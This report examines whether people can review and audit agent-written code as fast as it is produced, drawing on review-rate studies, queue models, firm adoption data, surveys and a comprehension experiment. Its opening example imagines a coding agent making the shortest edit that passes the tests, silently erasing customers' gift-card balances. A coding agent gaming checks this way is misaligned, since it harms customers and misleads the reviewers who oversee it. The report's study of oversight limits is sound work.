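# Human capacity to inspect and audit AI-generated systems at the rate they are produced

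## What it means to inspect software, and how fast people can do it

Human capacity to inspect AI-generated software is how much of it a group of people can examine in a given time at a stated reliability. It matters because people depend on programs they did not write, for payments, medical records and much else, and have usually relied on someone having inspected those programs first. A growing share of code comes from coding agents, which are language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that use tools to read, write, run and repair code with little step-by-step direction. An agent can write code in minutes that takes a person hours to read. Engineers and economists disagree about whether people can still find out what the resulting systems do, and about how much it matters if they cannot.

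In this report, a person inspects a system when they use evidence from the system itself, such as its code, output or records, to find out what it is, does or did. Relying on a builder's assurance that everything works is not inspection, whether the builder is a person or a program. Reading the code is the oldest way to inspect a system, and there are at least five others.

### One change and six questions about it

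Suppose an online shop's software sometimes calculates an order total below zero when a customer combines a discount code with a gift card, so the shop ends up paying the customer. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent. The agent finds the function that computes totals, edits it and runs the tests. One test fails, so the agent corrects its edit and runs the tests again. It then opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for approval. (Meta calls this a "diff", a word that elsewhere means the line-by-line comparison of old and new code.) This pull request changes 40 lines in three files. The shop keeps running the old code until somebody approves the change.

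In code review, a colleague or a second AI system reads the 40 lines to check whether the change is right before it joins the main code. A careful reader might notice that the agent has replaced every negative total with zero, which stops the payouts but also wipes out whatever the customer had left on the gift card.

Testing is narrower: it checks whether the program behaves correctly on particular inputs. For example, the engineer tries a €30 order with a €10 discount and a €25 gift card, and expects a total of zero with €5 left on the card. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the output is correct, in this case the engineer's own arithmetic. If the engineer checks only the total, the test passes even if the program fails to leave the €5 on the card.

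Once the change is live, people can inspect what the system is doing through its telemetry, the logs, measurements and traces that it produces as it runs. The shop's telemetry might include the number of orders with a total of zero. A monitor automatically checks such figures and raises an alert when one jumps. Monitoring can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but only after they have reached customers, and only if someone chose to record a figure that the fault affects.

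In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks whether it meets stated criteria. An auditor might check the gift-card balances against accounting rules, or check that every change in the past year had a recorded approval.

Formal verification is the most demanding of the six. It is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. It could establish that no combination of order, discount and card ever yields a negative total. The agent's flawed edit would still pass, because that specification doesn't mention the card balance.

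The remaining question is why the agent chose to overwrite negative totals. It may have misread the request, or training may have given it a habit of making the shortest edit that satisfies the tests. Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an engineer who has passing tests and a compact diff. The record may still not show whether a second run would have produced the same change, whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Reviewers of agent-written code are often in a similar position.

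The six forms also differ in how much human time they need. A test, a monitor or a proof takes effort to set up, but a computer can then rerun it with little further effort. Human review takes fresh effort for every change, so it should come under strain first if production speeds up. Review also has the longest record of measurement.

### How fast reviewers read

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan's 1976 paper from IBM, is the source of the classic figures. It describes a formal procedure for a team of about four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the code alone. The team then meets, and one member talks through every piece of logic and every branch at least once while the group looks for errors. They record errors without stopping to solve them. The coder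 makes the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checks them. If the repairs change more than five per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For systems programming, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for private preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. Inspectors found fewer errors after about two hours, so he advised limiting sessions to two hours and holding no more than two a day. At that length, a session covered about 300 lines. A thousand lines took each person eight hours of preparation and nearly seven of meetings, or about 59 person-hours for a team of four, excluding fixes. Inspection went faster for ordinary business programs, and a team at the insurer Aetna covered 539 statements an hour in its code meetings.

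Before anyone ran the program, inspections of design and code in one IBM systems project found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. At Aetna the share was 82 per cent, and no further errors appeared in acceptance testing or in the first six months of use. Fagan warned that IBM's results could not be taken as representative of every situation. Both percentages also leave out errors that nobody ever found, so the true shares may be lower.

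Thirty years later, the networking company Cisco provided a much larger sample. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to its MeetingPlace conferencing software, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which made the review tool, reported on the trade site CM Crossroads that the number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review went beyond 200 lines. The study led to advice that programmers still repeat, which is to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The firm wrote that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

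These limits are less firm than they look. Smart Bear measured how well people reviewed by the density of defects they found, which assumes that large and small changes contain defects at similar rates. But a large change may contain a lot of repetitive code with few defects. The firm derived its one-hour limit partly from its size and speed limits, though it also cited other research on concentration. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each. That is several times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous changes could account for much of it.

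A result from Cisco shows that review is hard to measure. In about 15 per cent of reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The defect count alone could not distinguish between these explanations, but after reading 300 such reviews, Smart Bear favoured the first.

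By then most companies had replaced long meetings with lighter review through a web or desktop tool. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of such a system at scale, based on about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. The whole process took a median of under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in three Microsoft projects. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Sadowski and colleagues suspected that the speed came from Google's culture of strict reviewing standards and quick answers, and that single reviewers and small changes helped.

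### What reviewers catch and miss

Most code review comments are not about bugs. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44 per cent of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14 per cent) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29 per cent of all comments.

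Other studies have had similar results. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. They found that 75 per cent did not affect the software's visible behaviour but made the code harder to understand or change. At Google, 2 of the 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent code change said that reviewers' comments had revealed a bug.

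None of this shows what share of bugs reviewers miss. A review may find no bugs because the change has none, and most changes at Google were tiny. Measuring what reviewers overlook requires counting the errors that surface later, as Fagan did. The Microsoft study does suggest which kinds of bugs reviewers are likely to miss. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that review seldom finds deep or design-level faults, and that reviewers who already know the code do better. Their interviewees named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and 91 per cent of the surveyed programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

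Code review does more than find bugs. The early Google employee who introduced it at the company wanted above all to make developers write code that others could understand. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, lists shared knowledge, collective ownership and teaching junior engineers among its purposes. Finding defects faster or more automatically would not by itself achieve any of these.

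### A queue of changes

Reading speed limits how many changes a team can review. As the team nears that limit, each change waits longer, and the wait grows more steeply than most people expect.

Take a team that can review 50 changes a week. Call its capacity μ and the number of arrivals a week λ, so that the load is ρ = λ/μ. In the simplest standard model, the long-run probability of finding exactly n changes in the system, waiting or under review, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The average number in the system is then ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals λ/(μ − λ). In any stable queue the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there, a result known as Little's law. Dividing by λ gives the average time from submission to finished review:

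average time = 1/(μ − λ)

With 40 arrivals a week that is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 48 it is half a week.

| Changes arriving per week | Load | Average number in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 working days |
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 working days |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 1 working day |
| 48 | 96% | 24 | 2.5 working days |
| 49 | 98% | 49 | 5 working days |
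| 54 | 108% | no stable average | grows without limit |

Raising arrivals by a fifth, from 40 to 48 a week, makes the average time five times as long. At 54 the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by about four changes a week, so after ten weeks about 40 are waiting and a new one takes about four working days to reach the front of the queue.

The model assumes that changes arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It treats the team as a single reviewer who takes one change at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody rushes, withdraws a change or skips the queue, and that no change needs a second review.

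Real teams break all of these assumptions. If every review took the same time, the average turnaround at 48 arrivals a week would be 1.3 days instead of 2.5. Bursts lengthen it, since an engineer who starts ten agents at once may submit ten changes in an afternoon. Second rounds of review also use capacity, but the arrival count doesn't include them. In all these cases, the backlog still grows if more work arrives than the team can do. Firms that adopted coding agents have since measured their own review delays.

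A team facing 54 changes could review them all by spending 7 per cent less time on each, but the waiting times would not show any resulting loss of review quality. The Cisco data suggest that hurried reviewers find fewer defects, so a figure for inspection capacity means little without a measure of how reliable the inspections are.

### The inspection-gap argument

The worry about AI-written software extends this picture from one team to software in general. It has three premises:

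1. Production of software is accelerating.
2. Human inspection has a ceiling.
3. Trust in a system requires human inspection.

If all three are true, the amount of software people can trust must fall behind the amount produced. "Trust" here means relying on software with good reason, not just being willing to use it. Suppose people can inspect at most C changes a week and can trust only what they have inspected. If P changes are produced that week, the trusted share is at most C/P. For the team above, that is at most half when 100 changes arrive and a tenth when 500 do. This limit falls whenever production grows faster than inspection capacity, even if inspection capacity and the amount of trusted software are also growing.

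In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues for the first two premises from an engineer's experience. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, while human reading speed has not changed. Osmani adds that raw output overstates the gain in useful work. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because someone still has to read the surplus lines.

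The upper limit on human inspection is harder to estimate. Fagan's rates and Cisco's are within a factor of about three of each other, which suggests that careful reading has a natural pace. The hours spent on review are more flexible. Google's developers reviewed for about three hours a week, and Houck reports research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7 per cent of their time on review, or just under three hours in a 40-hour week. A firm whose agents do most of the writing could ask its engineers for 15 hours instead. That would multiply capacity by five, but a second fivefold increase would take 75 hours a week, and Houck thinks that asking developers to review more is unsustainable. Tools might help engineers cover more code in the same hours. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests, and calls the tools that generate the extra code the best means of keeping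 up with it. Whether this raises the limit on human inspection or replaces some of that inspection depends on how well grounded the person's answer still is.

People already trust a great deal of code that nobody has read. Compilers translate programs into machine instructions, and hardly anyone checks the result, because compilers have been used for a long time and tested heavily. A defender of the premise can reply that people did inspect the compiler. The question is then how far inspecting one thing can justify trusting another, such as whether inspecting a sample justifies trusting the whole batch, or inspecting a test suite justifies trusting the code that passes it. Some teams have already stopped requiring a human to review each change.

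### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar argument into a model of the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

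cost to verify = w × t(i)/S

K is computing power plus the knowledge it can draw on, w is the checker's wage, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. The term t(i) is the time before the truth about a result is known, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects and years for an investment. Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B.

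Some tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a region the three economists call the "Runaway Risk Zone". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the wage is 1 and K is 0.5, so that firms automate the easier half of all tasks, but they can afford to verify only the easiest 40 per cent. A tenth of all tasks then run unverified. If K doubles, firms automate everything but can still verify only 40 per cent, so the unverified share rises from 10 per cent to 60 per cent.

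In this model, the limit on how much people can verify can even fall. Experience grows through routine work and deliberate practice, and it fades with time. If machines take over half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, the long-run stock of experience falls by half and, at an unchanged wage, every task costs twice as much to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe forces that raise the limit: better tools for observing what agents do, simulated practice for people, and liability rules that make firms willing to spend more on checking. They are wary of having AI verify AI because, although it is cheap, a checker that resembles the maker is likely to miss the same errors. Their model includes a penalty for this, which they assume is large but do not estimate.

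Much of the model's conclusion follows from two of its definitions. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution, not verification, once it becomes automatic, as a unit test does. "Verification" therefore covers only the checks that still need a person, so it is unsurprising that it stays scarce. They also write the premise about trust into an equation by letting only verified machine work add to productive capacity, so correct but unchecked output counts for nothing.

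They do allow for "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less effort than understanding how the machine reached it. Their examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs. A pull request can also be easy to verify if a short test settles whether it works. But the error may be somewhere nobody thought to check, as with the shop's gift cards, where the total was right but a balance was wrong.

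## Review queues at firms that adopted coding agents

When agents produce more changes than a team can review, the firm can move engineers from writing to reviewing, ask for better changes, let the queue grow or approve changes with less care. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton measured what happened at several hundred firms.

### How the economists compared firms

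Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines staff records, code changes from systems such as GitHub, tasks from systems such as Jira, calendars, and records of who used three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). This let the economists follow work from the first saved edit through review to the finished task. A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded them, and Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

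The paper has two versions. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports results from the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The August version covers 718 firms and ends in March 2026. Most of its estimates are smaller. For example, it estimates that lines of code rose 30 per cent after firms adopted agents, compared with 44 per cent in the November version. The versions cover different firms and months, so the difference alone does not show that the effect is growing.

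Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Comparing a single firm before and after adoption would mix the effect of the agents with everything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose firm A adopts agents in January and firm B in September. By June, A's engineers submit 40 per cent more pull requests than a year earlier, and B's submit 10 per cent more. B had no agents yet, so its growth is an estimate of how much A would have grown without them. The other 30 percentage points are the estimated effect of the agents. The economists combined many such comparisons among firms that adopted early, late or never.

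The estimates are causal only if the firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because a firm usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval and runs a pilot before it buys such a tool. How long this takes varies a lot, for reasons that may have little to do with the firm's growth. But the assumption would fail if a firm rushed its purchase for a big launch, or rewrote its review rules in the month it bought the tool.

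The design measures the effect on a whole firm, including engineers who rarely use the agents, so heavy users probably changed more than the averages suggest.

### What changed after adoption

Woodruff gives these estimates from the November version:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
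| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review, once a reviewer has started | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

A Jira issue is a record of one task, such as fixing the gift-card total in the earlier example, and it counts as resolved once the code is live. Lines of code grew about three times as much as resolved issues. This comparison could be misleading if tasks had become larger. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

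The simple queue model predicts longer waits like these, but it also allows for much worse ones. An increase of 35.7 per cent in pull requests would have exceeded the capacity of a team already using 80 per cent of its review capacity. The typical firm evidently had some slack or created some, and the labour estimates suggest that it shifted staff time from writing code to reviewing it.

Dividing one average by another gives a rough estimate of output per hour of work. Lines of code per unit of coding labour rose by about 86 per cent (1.44 divided by 0.773), while lines per unit of review labour hardly changed (1.44 divided by 1.434). This suggests that agents made writing code much faster but did not change the pace of review. The estimate is crude because a firm may carry different weight in each average, but it fits the premise that human reading has a natural speed.

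Active review time per pull request rose by 58.5 per cent, but much of the increase was probably time spent waiting between rounds, while an author revised the code or a reviewer was busy elsewhere. The number of pull requests also rose by 35.7 per cent, so if active review time measured hours of reading, total reading would have more than doubled. Review labour rose by only 43 per cent.

### More drafts and worse drafts

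Agents can add to review work by producing more changes or changes that need more correction. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both the number and the quality of drafts engineers produce, and those drafts must pass review before they become finished software.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why draft quality matters. Suppose a team can do 150 reviews a week, and a draft has the same chance q of passing each review. An accepted change then needs 1/q reviews on average, so the team can finish at most 150 × q changes a week.

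| Situation | Drafts per week | Chance of passing | Reviews needed | Changes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 80% | 125 | 100 |
| More drafts of the same quality | 136 | 80% | 170 | 120 |
| More drafts of lower quality | 136 | 70% | 194 | 105 |

With 36 per cent more drafts of the same quality, the team finishes 20 per cent more work. If the chance that a draft passes review also falls to 70 per cent, the team finishes only 5 per cent more. Writing more drafts would only lengthen the queue, so some engineers would do better to switch from writing to reviewing.

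The August version contains some evidence that quality fell, since reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. It argues that adding reviewers may therefore address the wrong cause. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because stricter reviewers would also send back more changes even if quality had not fallen. More comments also do not necessarily mean more human scrutiny. In the November data, 79.1 per cent of firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

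Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent and then levels off because, as in the example above, reviewers have no time left to check additional drafts. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 per cent, leaving firms with about 2.8 times as much finished software as in the first case.

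The simulation's two numbers are projections, so they are much less certain than the measured effects. The simulation extends relationships from data ending in August 2026 over five years, and the agents will change during that time. If agents wrote better drafts, there would be less review work even if nobody read any faster. A firm could also stop requiring human approval, and then the limit would no longer apply in the same form.

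Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In the November data, someone who already knew the code carried out 82.8 per cent of reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, which a firm cannot increase simply by spending money. Pipeline Mag recounts an extreme case from the economists' interviews. Only one senior engineer had the authority to approve changes to a junior engineer's project, and could look at the work about once a week. Because the limit came from the approval rule, allowing a second approver might have helped more than faster reading.

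### A working safeguard or a rubber stamp

Shortly before reading the November version, Woodruff had published an essay arguing that when output triples, review either becomes the whole job or turns into a rubber stamp, and that the latter happens on most teams. Woodruff's view changed because the economists found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, while bug reports did not rise. Woodruff now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load, and the bottleneck as a sign that it is working.

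There is good evidence that reviewers at these firms did not resort to wholesale rubber-stamping. That should have led to shorter active review and fewer comments, but active review became longer and comments increased. Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded by "reading harder", but the labour figures support only the weaker claim that reviewers spent more time in total and about as much per line as before.

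Woodruff also attributes the gap between 35.7 per cent more pull requests and 13.7 per cent more finished tasks to reviewers who caught mistakes and sent them back. That may explain some of it. A longer wait cannot explain the gap on its own, because in a stable queue work leaves at the same rate as it arrives, however long the wait. But engineers may also have split tasks into more pull requests, abandoned drafts of their own accord, or submitted small improvements that belonged to no Jira issue. The published averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

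The bug reports are the weakest part of the case. A team may discover a fault months after approving it, and an engineer whose agent fixes a small bug immediately may never file a report. A count of reports also gives a trivial display error the same weight as a failure that stops customers from paying. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages, and that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, so review may have held up better there than elsewhere.

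One of the economists' 21 interviews concerned a company where faulty AI-generated code had got past whatever checks existed and caused outages. The company then required a senior engineer to approve any code that AI had written. Such rules are another possible reason for longer waits, and Pipeline Mag notes that they could account for part of the August results. If a firm adopts agents, suffers an outage and tightens its rules, the difference-in-differences comparison counts the resulting delay as an effect of adoption. In a sense it is, but the delay comes from a deliberate decision to inspect more, not from reviewers who cannot keep up.

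Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Awan found the same changes among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so the before-and-after comparison alone does not show that agents caused them.

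Awan's comparison does not fully rule out AI as a cause, because developers in the control group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the repository, or picked up habits from colleagues elsewhere. A general decline in scrutiny would also matter for inspection whatever its cause. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every hasty approval to agents. The only large change Awan could attribute to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer. Developers also tested slightly more.

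### From lines of code to releases

Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, whereas Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 individual developers by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use. Their paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone.

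Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. Developers from the same period who appeared not to use AI would have made a poor comparison group, because many were probably using it privately. The researchers checked that the two groups had not begun to diverge before adoption, and tested their method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks make it more credible that adopting agents caused the differences, but they cannot rule out that some developers adopted an agent because a busy period was about to begin.

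The table shows the combined effect of all three generations on an adopter's output.

| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions of the software) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work that remains at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

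With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, one stage of such a model looks like this:

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Suppose X and H both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling X raises output to 1.21, and multiplying X by ten raises output to 1.26. Output never passes 1.26, however much code arrives, unless people put in more effort.

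Most of the decline from 17.3 to 1.3 happens before a colleague reviews anything. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold, and a developer opens a pull request before anyone else reviews it. Only the later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, could reflect waiting for approval, and it has other possible causes. For example, a project that publishes a new version every month may put more changes into each one.

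The figures for lines and pull requests imply that adopters' pull requests became about seven times as long on average, whereas in Chen and Stratton's November estimates the average grew by about 6 per cent. Among other differences, the first study follows developers who adopted the tools, largely through their public projects, while the second averages over everyone at companies, where developers have colleagues and review rules. A few very large additions of generated code could also account for much of the rise in lines. The 17-fold increase in lines is therefore a poor guide to how much more code a typical reviewer at a company has to read.

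Review may not be the only bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number generally rose from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. Either the additional applications were poor or users had not found them yet. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, and the data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

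### What reviewers report

Researchers have mostly had to ask people how carefully they read the changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers and 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there. Most of the interviewees had especially heavy review loads. The researchers emailed the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and about 9 per cent replied.

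The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, roughly two to three times the 2018 average for Google's developers. However, the two companies differ, and Newman and colleagues surveyed only people who had recently been active in reviews. Of those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent said keeping up with the volume had become harder, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. The next table gives some of their answers about particular problems.

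| Experience as a reviewer | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

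Each of these questions went to a random subset of the 2,590 people in the sample, and 242 to 317 people answered each one. The answers are recollections, and people may blame a new tool for old frustrations. But respondents did not complain about everything. They reported that descriptions had improved, which agrees with Awan's finding that descriptions had grown longer, and as many people saw fewer untested changes as saw more.

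The answers about thoroughness give some reason to doubt that review works as a safeguard. A review can take longer overall while the reviewer still feels rushed, because the change may spend most of that time waiting. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" pull requests. Another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". These opinions come from a single company and cannot establish how common the practice is, but they do show that longer delays and shallower reading can occur in the same workplace.

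Seventy-one per cent of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as whether a change addresses the right problem and fits the system's design, while fourteen per cent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now caught many small faults before a person looked. Others seemed to have had little choice, since they no longer had time to read everything. Bacchelli and Bird found that review was poor at catching design faults, so the shift could improve it, but only if something else reliably catches the small errors.

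Newman and colleagues examined whether AI review tools, the obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewers, were associated with less difficulty keeping up. They found no such association for any of their four measures of use and exposure. The 82 per cent of respondents who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded, so this correlation does not show that the tools fail. Among users, 78 per cent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent said that it had made them faster. Reviewers can still fall behind if the number of changes grows faster than their reviews speed up. Testing whether AI review reduces the load would require giving it to some teams and not to others, but only 1 per cent of respondents at this company had no experience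 of it.

Users reported two problems that affect how far AI can replace human reading. Fifty-four per cent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. When asked which measures outside AI review helped most, respondents most often chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. This may improve the drafts, but it shifts some of the inspection time from the reviewer to the person who asked the agent for the code. Newman and colleagues measured how helpful respondents found this practice but did not measure whether fewer faults got through.

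In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific and did not aim for a representative sample, so the 69 per cent figure describes these users' opinions, not the share of teams that have fallen behind. Fifty-two per cent said they still carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 21 per cent relied on another developer to check it, and only 12 per cent on another AI tool.

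Even careful code review misses part of what an agent does. While it works, an agent may ask permission to run a command, open a file of passwords or connect to an outside service, and these actions may not appear in the pull request. Among the careful code reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so in many cases nobody could have inspected them afterwards.

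A survey by the engineering publication LeadDev points the same way, but CodeRabbit, which paid for it, sells AI code review and so has an interest in the result. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, an arrangement that Catalini and colleagues warned about. Fourteen per cent had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

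## What programmers could explain about code an agent wrote

Surveys record how well people think they understand agent-written code, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested understanding directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, half using a coding agent and half writing the code themselves with help from a chatbot, and then answered questions about their own code. The students who used the agent built better games but knew less about their code.

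### Building a game with and without an agent

The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe called "zic-zac-zoe". Players take turns placing two symbols each on a five-by-five board, and the first to fill a row or column wins. Students had 50 minutes to write it from three starter files, which held the page's structure, its styling and the game's rules.

The researchers assigned the tools at random. The agent edited the files itself, summarised what it had done and let the student accept or reject the edits. The chatbot could not see the student's files and gave only generic snippets of at most five lines, so the student had to write the code or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Nobody told the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

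An AI model scored each game against 15 rules, such as whether a full column ended the game. Its scores agreed almost perfectly with those of a researcher who marked 20 games by hand. Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Half the questions tested recall, such as recognizing which of two equivalent snippets came from the student's program. The other half tested reasoning about what a snippet was for, or what would happen if it changed.

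One reasoning question showed a function that goes through the squares on the page and writes into each the symbol from the matching cell of the stored board. It asked for the function's main purpose and offered four answers:

- to set up an empty board for each new game
- to turn the board from a grid into a single list
- to make the displayed board match the current state of the game (correct)
- to save the state of the board for later moves

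The table gives the average scores. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
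| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four rows, agent users averaged about 67 per cent and chatbot users 84 per cent. The gap was widest when students had to recognise their own code. Agent users did little better on that task than the 50 per cent they would have scored by guessing between the two snippets. Forgetting a line is less serious than not knowing what a function is for, because a programmer can look up the line in seconds but relies on knowing the function's purpose to decide where to look for a fault.

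Agent users did just as well at predicting the effect of a change, which is close to what a code reviewer has to judge. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users had learned how the website behaved without learning how the code produced that behaviour.

### Why the agent users could still extend their games

The students next had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for occupying all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot this time. The students who had used the agent earlier scored 3.8 percentage points higher, after adjusting for scores on an earlier web-programming quiz, although their weaker understanding alone should have led to lower scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so there may have been no difference.

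Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. To add the four-corner rule, an agent user typically started from a game that already detected wins correctly, but had to work out where it did so. A chatbot user might know exactly where the new rule belonged and have a faulty win detector to attach it to. The researchers estimated both effects with a path model, a set of regressions that splits a total difference into the routes by which it may have arisen. In percentage points:

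total (+3.8) = better first game (+17.7) + weaker comprehension (−20.4) + everything else (+6.5)

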